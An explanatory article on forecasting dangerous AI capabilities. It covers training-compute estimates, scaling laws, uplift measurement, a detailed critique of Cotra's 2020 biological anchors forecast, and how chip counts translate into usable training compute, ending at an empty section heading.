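# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities, and where compute estimates mislead

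## What a forecast of dangerous AI capability is made of

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating when AI systems will be able to do things that could cause serious harm, or how likely they are to have that ability by a given date. Much of the work concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some concerns AI systems that take over AI research. Developers use the forecasts to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards, and governments use them to decide which models to inspect. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are already known, so there is little evidence yet about which methods work.

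A forecast of dangerous AI capability has five parts: a target, an indicator, a trend, a conversion rule, and a date or probability. Suppose a water regulator asks when an AI model will be able to break into a utility's control network without expert guidance. That ability is the target. Nobody can test it in models that don't exist yet, so the forecaster picks an indicator, something measurable today that should rise along with the ability. In this example, the indicator is the amount of computation used to train the largest models. The trend is how fast that amount grows. Say the largest training run so far used 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the figure grows fivefold a year. After talking to security engineers, the forecaster judges that a model trained with 10^27 operations could manage the break-in, which is the conversion rule. A tenfold increase at that growth rate takes about 17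 months, which sets the date of the forecast.

The example is invented, but its growth rate is the one that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review published by the UK government, gives for the most compute-intensive models. The forecast's weak point is the conversion rule, which is based on a conversation with some engineers, while the growth trend is based on years of data. If growth is fourfold a year, the forecast date moves back by only three months. If the true threshold is 10^28 operations, the date moves back by 17 months, and if it is 10^26, the dangerous model already exists.

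### Where each part can go wrong

A forecast with a vague target is unreliable even if the arithmetic is sound. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is reasonable, since automating all labour also requires employers to adopt the machines, but it is large for a difference in definition. The water regulator would have to specify which network the forecast covers, how well it is defended, how many attempts the model gets, and how much computation it may use.

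Training compute is only one possible indicator. Another is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks used to score and compare models. A forecaster could, for example, count how many simulated control networks each new model breaks into. A third is expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical estimates from experts and combine them. Benchmark scores look more direct than compute, but they depend on more than the model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the joint product of the model, the version of the test, the instructions, the computation allowed and the marking method. A change in any of the last four can change the score even if the model stays the same.

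CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from an AI safety centre, describes two basic techniques for estimating the trend. One uses the average of a few similar past cases as a baseline. The other fits a growth rate to past data and extends it, as the water forecaster did. Extending a trend assumes that growth will neither speed up nor slow down.

Because every part of a forecast is uncertain, a careful forecaster gives a probability along with the date, such as a 30% chance by the end of 2028. The test of these probabilities is calibration, or how closely they match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 30% chance, about thirty of them happen. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from many people, has a good calibration record on short-term questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that this record does not guarantee accuracy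 on unprecedented events, and most of the interesting events in AI capability forecasting are unprecedented.

### Capability, uplift and risk

The regulator asked about a capability, meaning what a model can do under stated conditions. But the regulator probably cares about whether anyone will poison the water, which also depends on two other quantities.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other tools they would have had. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses search engines, openly available documents and ordinary software as the baseline. A model might answer every exam question about industrial control systems and still provide no uplift, because the manuals are online. A model that cannot complete a break-in alone may still provide uplift by getting a mediocre attacker past the one step where they would have given up.

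Researchers measure uplift with a controlled trial in which one group has the model and a comparable group does not. Some developers have written such trials into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy that relies on them to detect "material uplift", and criticises the policy for never defining how much uplift is material. Good trials are scarce. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* faults the existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for samples that were too small, missing control groups and methods too different to compare.

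Uplift also varies by weapon and by kind of help, so one figure cannot summarize it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The uplift was most worrying for radiological weapons and smallest for biological ones. For chemical weapons, the evaluation detected no gain in scientific accuracy, but the model's help in improving the practical side of an existing plan came close to the threshold for concern. The paper notes that even a result above a threshold does not show that a plan would work, that anyone tried it, or that the public can get the model without its safeguards.

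A capability forecast leaves out some of the facts that determine risk, meaning the probability and severity of actual harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists several: how many people want to attack and have the means, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with an emergency. Risk could fall even as capability grew as forecast, for example if every utility took its control network off the internet. It could also jump without any new capability if a hostile group acquired an existing model.

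The quantities also differ in timing, because a developer may hold a capable model for months before releasing it. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish the date when a capability first exists from the dates when it is widely used and when it affects society. So turning a capability forecast into a risk forecast requires more conversion rules, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Counting training compute

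Training compute, the indicator in the example, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The models at issue are very large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means showing the model data and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. For a language model, the data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

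A total in FLOP is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler's example, the Nvidia A100, has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, though real chips do not sustain their top speed for that long. Inference compute is a separate quantity, the number of operations a trained model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task.

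A rule of thumb gives training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens the model processes. The six comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much, or four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

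6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rule is old by the standards of the field, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still uses it. It also matches an example in the European Commission's guidelines for AI developers. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule remains an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left out a part of the computation that grows with the length of the passage a model reads at once, because that part was small in their experiments, which used passages of 1,024 tokens.

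### Why forecasters like compute

The formula explains much of compute's appeal. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training begins, so the total compute is known, at least roughly, months before there is a model to test. Compute is also a single number, whereas data quality has many dimensions and benchmarks go out of date. It also tracks cost: Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26, at optimistic 2024 rental rates and excluding salaries and preliminary experiments. A forecaster who knows what companies can afford can therefore estimate the largest training runs they could undertake. Legislators have written compute thresholds into law for much the same reasons.

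But the advantage has shrunk for anyone outside the companies. Costa audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the parameters private, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample released in 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a measured time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. The sample doesn't cover the whole industry, but seven data points clustered at earlier dates are very little evidence for how compute converts into ability.

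### What a scaling law predicts

The best evidence that compute helps with forecasting comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%.

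In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that, given enough data and a well-chosen model size, loss falls as a power of compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss and C₀ a constant fitted to the data. The exponent is tiny. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes roughly a million times the compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, makes the same point about size: halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The law mattered because it held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could train small models cheaply and predict the loss of a big one before paying for it.

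Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the recipe two years later in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They calculated that Gopher, a large language model of the time, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as many tokens for the same compute. To check, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher. This gave the field a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The worked example above has more than 200, which need not be a mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the ratio of 20 only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained for longer takes less compute each time it runs.

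In 2026 the basic finding still holds, but its limits are clearer than they were in 2020. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models trained on particle physics data, then predicted the loss of five larger models trained with up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. All five losses were within 1% of the prediction. For language models, the classical laws assume that developers can always find fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) argues that training is entering a period when fresh text is limited and extra compute goes into repeating or paraphrasing existing text, which calls for different formulas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaling laws empirical regularities that may fail beyond the range of past experience.

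### Why loss does not reveal dangerous skills

Even if the law held perfectly and the water forecaster knew next year's loss to within 1%, the regulator would still know little about how well a model could attack control networks. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and text about such attacks makes up a very small share of it. The average can fall a little while that skill improves greatly or not at all.

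Scoring tasks as all-or-nothing also makes forecasting harder. A break-in with ten steps succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 60% of the time completes about one attempt in 165, while a model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes about one in three. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden leap when only completed break-ins are counted. Researchers call such leaps emergent capabilities and still disagree about how many are products of the scoring.

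*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) measured how common irregular progress is, using 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped late, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Small changes in set-up also mattered. One test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one team's experiments and an up-and-down curve in another's. These were ordinary language tasks, not dangerous ones, and Lourie, Hu and Cho allow that better methods may yet fix the problem.

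More recent work gives slightly more support to loss as a predictor of capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with equal loss have similar capabilities as long as they learned from the same mix of data, though the relationship between loss and capability is not always predictable. This finding helps a developer planning a larger version of its own model much more than it helps an outsider comparing models from different companies. The outsider cannot hold the data fixed or see the additional training that companies apply after the main run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to that later training as a source of large differences between models with similar compute.

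### Two ways for a total to mislead

Developers also need less training compute each year to reach the same capability, because their methods improve. This is called algorithmic progress. Forecasters account for it by calculating effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. If methods improve threefold a year, a plausible but very uncertain rate, the water forecaster's indicator grows fifteenfold a year instead of fivefold, and the 17 months become 10. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a real example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it probably used less training compute than the company's earlier GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range of benchmarks. Extra inference compute can also raise performance without adding to the training total.

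A raw total can overstate or understate danger. It overstates danger when it counts in full things that add little, such as idle chips, overlapping tests, or isolated skills that no attacker could combine. Sums and averages that count every chip, test or capability equally are especially prone to this. A raw total understates danger when better algorithms, or AI systems that help with AI research, raise capability without any faster growth in compute. The water regulator will expect the break-in too early if the forecast counts idle chips and too late if it ignores better algorithms.

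## The 2020 biological anchors forecast

The best-known forecast based on training compute underestimated the effect of better algorithms, and its date now looks about twenty years too late. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote it in 2020. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That is a far broader capability than breaking into a water utility, though such a model could presumably do that too.

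The indicator was training compute, and the hard part was again the conversion rule, because nobody knew how many FLOP would be enough. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways to estimate, in FLOP, what it took to produce one. She chose six, which she called anchors. Each gives a range for the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She then projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement, and how quickly cheaper chips and larger budgets would increase the compute a developer could afford. The chance that somebody can train the model in a given year is the chance that the requirement has fallen below what a developer can afford.

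### From the brain to a training run

Four of the six anchors start from the brain's speed. The brain has up to about 10^15 connections between nerve cells, and each fires roughly once a second. If one firing is worth one FLOP, the brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra raised this tenfold for a machine, to 10^16. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, had found that machines tend to use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, which suggested a larger penalty. But a useful AI needs only the skills that people want from it, while the brain evolved to do much else, which suggested a smaller one. The researcher Rohin Shah, in a summary posted beneath Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), describes the tenfold penalty as an intuitive guess.

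Speed then has to become size. In the neural networks of 2020, running at human pace, each parameter accounted for somewhere between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per second. Cotra used a central value of about 30, which gives a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters. For the training compute she wrote, in effect:

C = F × H × K × P^0.8

Here F is the model's speed (10^16), P is the number of parameters, and K × P^0.8 is the number of data points the model must learn from, which Shah puts at about 10^13. K is a constant fitted to earlier language models. H is the horizon, the time in seconds that the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. A second is enough for guessing the next word, but the horizon for scientific research could be years.

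With a horizon of one second, the middle values multiply to 10^29 FLOP. Cotra multiplied whole ranges instead of middle values and got about 10^30. Every tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies the estimate by ten, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore defined three anchors with different horizons: short (up to about 17 minutes), medium (up to 12 days) and long (up to 32 years).

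The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a long horizon but cuts the parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in human DNA. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's speed by the billion seconds a person takes to reach full productivity to get 10^24 FLOP, then by about 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently than children. For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed 10^21 animals alive at a time, each about as complex as a nematode worm and running at 10^4 FLOP per second, for 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 FLOP.

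| Anchor | Typical requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | more than 10^41 | 10% |

The weights are judgements, but Cotra gave reasons for them. The lifetime anchor got only 5% because it implied that a company might already have built transformative AI by accident. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, was trained in 2019 with 10^23 FLOP for only about $1 million. The mouse genome is about as large as ours, so the genome anchor implied that about $2 million should be enough to train a network that picks up new games as a mouse-sized brain might, but nobody had managed to train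 one.

Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as the cautious default but gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways to shorten the horizon. She thought evolution, the anchor at the far end of the range, was a wasteful way to design anything. AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than evolution did in a second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more intelligent than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

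### Spending, chip prices and algorithms

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022). A medium-horizon training run would therefore have cost 300 quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable.

She projected that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it levelled off after roughly a millionfold improvement. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) breaks down the first 20 years of that improvement. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Three further factors of 2 come from designs changing more slowly, which lets manufacturers spread their research costs and produce at larger scale. Multiplied together, these factors give a 144-fold improvement.

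In the forecast, spending on the largest training run rises from about $1 million to $1 billion by 2025, then doubles every two years until about 2040. The ceiling is 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, somewhat more than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a fixed result every two to three years, or every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor. She capped the total gain at between tenfold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

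A rough calculation for 2050 shows how these fit together. Thirty years of price declines make a dollar go about 4,000 times further, so it buys 4 × 10^20 FLOP. With a budget of $300 billion, a developer can afford 1.2 × 10^32. Meanwhile better algorithms have halved the medium-horizon requirement every two years until they reached that anchor's limit, a thousandfold gain, which leaves 3 × 10^31. The run has become affordable, probably a few years earlier. The three cheaper anchors hold 35% of the weight between them, so the 50% mark falls about halfway through the medium-horizon anchor's 30%, and the forecast's median lands near 2050. (The real model uses wide, overlapping ranges, so this is only approximately how it works.)

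Cotra's own calculation gave a median of 2052. In its explanation of the model, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks compute trends, gives probabilities of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model covers only whether somebody can afford the compute. Regulation or a lack of data could delay transformative AI, and a cheaper route than one giant training run could bring it forward. Cotra guessed that these effects roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

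### How fast effective compute grew

Cotra was the first to revise the forecast, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She moved her median for transformative AI earlier, to 2040, and recalled having given it about a 15% chance by 2036. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a revision of the model that accounted for AI systems speeding up AI research. This moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043, though the new date soon looked too late.

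The more useful check came in 2025, when John Crox published a report card on Davidson's version, using Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what AI companies would do next. Alexander relied on it for his second essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They came close on spending and the price of computation, which is impressive for a forecast made before the data-centre boom, but they didn't account for developers training for longer. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to be about 30% a year but which was measured at 200%, a tripling.

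The 30% is based on one study of image classification, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six well-known image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. Over the period, the requirement halved about every 16 months, which is a 68% gain in efficiency per year.

Cotra then lowered this rate by judgement. She argued that image classification is a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers try to improve directly. Nobody can work on transformative AI that directly, and it might also need progress on several separate problems at once. The argument was sensible, but her adjustment went in the wrong direction. Alexander cites later research that found the measured pace varies by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was by then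 an easy task, with less left to improve than at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other.

To see how much the error mattered, suppose effective compute has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between the largest models of 2020 and the medium-horizon anchor.

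At 3.6-fold growth: 12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years

At 10.7-fold growth: 12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11.7 years

The ten-year difference has three sources. If algorithmic progress made up 1.3-fold of the forecast's 3.6-fold annual growth, the forecast assumed that ordinary compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year. Using Hernandez and Brown's rate without Cotra's discount shortens the forecast from 21.6 years to 18.0. Using the measured tripling instead shortens it to 13.1. Correcting the growth in ordinary compute, which was about 3.6-fold a year (matching the forecast's total only by coincidence), removes the last year and a half. Relying on a single old image benchmark therefore caused more of the error than Cotra's discount did.

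This greatly simplifies the model. Cotra's growth rates were not constant. She put the thousandfold rise in spending before 2025, and her rates for the following fifteen years multiply to only about 2.4-fold a year. She also limited algorithmic progress. At a tripling every year, a thousandfold gain takes just over six years, so using the measured rate in her spreadsheet would have reached the limit on some anchors before 2030. Finally, the requirement is a probability distribution that spans far more than 12 orders of magnitude.

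With the measured inputs, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that Alexander uses more or less interchangeably with transformative AI. He remarks, correctly, that this matches the current mood, but agreement with present opinion is a much weaker test than agreement with events. Crox's data were a test of the growth rates, but not of whether 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or any other anchor, is the right amount of compute.

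### Does algorithmic progress have a single rate?

Even the corrected figure is less reliable than it looks, because a gain in efficiency depends on the level of performance used to measure it. Christiano's comparison of chess programs, which Alexander's 2022 essay reproduces, shows this. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. A program with about 20 more years of algorithmic progress could have won that tournament with 50 times less compute, a gain of some 22% a year. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000, so software seems to have contributed much less than hardware. But Fritz could not reach the 2015 level of play at any realistic scale, so the gain from better algorithms is enormous when measured at that level.

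Mark Xu, another researcher in that discussion, offered the explanation that each algorithm has a range within which extra compute improves it, and that returns fall off steeply beyond that range. New algorithms are sometimes only a little better at small scale and mainly extend the range. If he is right, a tripling measured on the largest models is weak evidence about small ones, and forecasters could not simply multiply algorithms and compute as independent factors. Part of the tripling may exist only because training runs grew so fast, and that part would fade if they stopped growing.

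Measured rates have varied. Besides their image result, Hernandez and Brown reported that the time to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months over 21 years. An Epoch AI analysis from December 2022 gave a halving time of nine months, or about 2.5-fold progress a year. The tripling in Crox's report card corresponds to a halving time of seven to eight months.

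### What the tournament forecasters expected

It is fairer to compare Cotra's forecast with other forecasts as well as with later measurements. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people answered forecasting questions about catastrophic risks and related topics. Eighty of them were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Some questions closely matched Cotra's inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* uses the answers of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who addressed those questions as inputs to Cotra's model.

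| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

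With the superforecasters' three rates, effective compute grows about twofold a year, and the model's median moves to around 2090. Most of that shift comes from the slow growth in spending. Many forecasters had started from what a large training run cost at the time and applied a modest multiple, whereas Cotra had worked backwards from what companies and governments could pay if they believed the result was worth it.

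The tournament's questions did not exactly match Cotra's. The tournament asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that large buyers get. Its question about algorithms covered only image classification, so the superforecasters' faster rate does not prove that they understood frontier AI better. Still, by 2023 Epoch AI's estimates had already exceeded the $35 million forecast for 2024. Both forecasts of FLOP per dollar were wrong, and Cotra's was certain to end up closer, but she had revised hers in the same year as the tournament. Hadshar thought it too early to say whose forecast of how fast prices would fall was more accurate.

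Most of the superforecasters did not believe the forecast that their own inputs produced. With those inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. The direct question used a different definition, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap.

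### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected the whole method in December 2021. His main example was a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated when computers would match the brain's speed and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky compared the reasoning to noticing that a brain uses 20 watts and concluding that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy in quite different ways, and he saw no reason to expect them to use computation in the same way. He also thought AGI would come from some new method rather than a more efficient version of the methods of 2020. He thought new methods were more likely to bring AGI sooner than to delay it, so he expected Cotra's date to be too late.

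Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism attacked assumptions about how transformative AI would arrive that Cotra had explicitly not made. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the model: because training one gigantic network is an unusually brute-force route, the date when somebody can afford it works as a soft upper limit. This is a fair defence of the framework, and an early arrival would not refute such a forecast. But Cotra also published a median and adopted it as her own, and that median was inaccurate.

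Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to both camps, made a more direct case for compute. He argued that forecasters should give it the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. His argument has held up well on the available evidence. Alexander concluded in 2026 that no new paradigm had yet appeared and that the scaling laws had mostly held. Still, Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the forecast's error.

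The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that, beneath its anchors and weights, the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. (Moore's law is the long-standing pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford almost any requirement. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that this one was still useful because it turned them into a date. He was right that chip prices did not make the forecast fail. But nostalgebraist had also mentioned, almost in passing, that the algorithmic input rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and that input is where the model failed. Nostalgebraist's broader point, that an elaborate model can depend on one or two poorly researched numbers, has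 held up better than anything else written about the model at the time.

Nobody caught this by varying the inputs, although Alexander tried in 2022. He changed the anchor weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in chip prices and sped up algorithmic progress to roughly Hernandez and Brown's rate. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, which made the model look robust. However, the faster algorithms partly offset the tighter spending and slower price declines, and he never tried a rate of algorithmic progress anywhere near a tripling.

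Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified the underlying problem that same year. Cotra had given the compute requirement an enormous range but had entered price declines and algorithmic progress as single values. With no uncertainty about these trends, the model was bound to be overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Hobbhahn also expected faster algorithmic progress, and in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* he considered 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. Cotra responds that she flagged her weakest inputs and published a spreadsheet so that readers could change them, but flagging an input as weak does not widen the forecast.

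Alexander's 2026 essay reopened the debate with a partial defence of the forecast. He argued that Cotra had the right framework and nearly the right inputs, but that one bad estimate made the forecast date badly wrong. He also argued that the stranger high and low anchors cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely have changed the result.

Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that if a method yields an anchor based almost entirely on worms, its more respectable-looking anchors deserve suspicion too, even if the absurd ones balance out. A chain of rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors tend to offset one another, but not when one guess could be off by any amount. The critics also disputed that the paradigm had held, since developers have gained a great deal since 2024 from extra inference compute, which Cotra's model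 leaves out. A defender of the model responded that the gain is small compared with the many orders of magnitude already achieved in training, and that extra inference compute soon costs more than hiring a person. The cost comparison depends on prices, which keep falling.

People disagreed most sharply about what the model is for. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, had commented beneath *Draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra's framework was to AI forecasting what climate models are to climate forecasting. He recalled going through her spreadsheet at the time, replacing the inputs he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030. His critics asked how useful a model is if one careful person can get 2030 from it and another 2050, and they suspected that the intuition had come before the modeling. Kokotajlo answered that, as he remembered it, working through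 the model had changed his intuitions. Both accounts can be true, but he and Cotra used the same spreadsheet, so the twenty-year difference came from their inputs.

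## Chip counts and usable training compute

Cotra estimated the size of training runs from budgets. Outsiders can instead estimate what a company or country could train today from its chips, using public records such as sales figures, building permits and satellite images. The number of chips multiplied by their speed gives an upper limit on training compute, but actual training runs fall far below it. By a rough calculation, all of OpenAI's final training runs in 2025 together used about 1% of the compute its chips could theoretically have provided.

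The steps from chips to a training run fit in one line:

C = n × s × t × u × a

Here n is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and t is the training time in seconds. Utilisation, u, is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves, and a is the share of the chips that work on the run. For example, a company might have 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and 90 days (7.8 million seconds) to train a model.

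| Step | Illustrative assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | Every chip runs at peak speed | 7.8 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Other uses | Half the chips serve other purposes | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The paper figure is nearly six times the final one. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a forecaster who mistakes the paper figure for the final one will expect a dangerous model about 13 months too early.

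### Utilisation and failures

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of training runs assuming a utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training. They chose a lower range than usual because the chip, Nvidia's H800, has slower connections than the H100 it derives from. Even so, the 35% in the example is optimistic. At 15%, the final result drops from 1.4 × 10^26 to 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

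Utilisation is even lower in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, because the chips spend much of that stage generating the attempts. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Both ranges are assumptions, because outsiders can rarely measure utilisation.

Figures for failures are even scarcer. Denain and Wu cite failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs as reasons experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs, but they don't quantify any of them. A forecaster also has to check whether a utilisation figure already allows for stoppages. A run that achieves 35% utilisation while running but is stopped a tenth of the time averages 31.5%.

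Compute estimates leave a lot of room for error even for a well-studied training run. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, than about the FLOP. It estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. Combining the low ends and then the high ends of those ranges gives a theoretical total of 3.1 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

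### Chips of different generations

A simple tally counts a chip from 2020 and one from 2025 equally, so Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 |
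| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.5 |

Converting chip counts to computing power can greatly change a company's apparent share. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2024, Google took delivery of about 416,000 TPU v5e chips, while Nvidia sold about 551,000 H100s and H200s. Google's chips made up 43% of the combined count but only 13% of the computing power.

Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, half its 8-bit speed. Multiplying H100-equivalents by the 8-bit speed therefore overestimates the compute of a 16-bit run by a factor of two. In Denain and Wu's sample of Chinese models, only MiniMax-M2 used 8-bit training.

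H100-equivalents also leave out memory, connections between chips, and software. Nvidia gave the H20 little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it may serve customers better than an H100, despite counting as 15% of one. This omission also affects growth rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

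### Power

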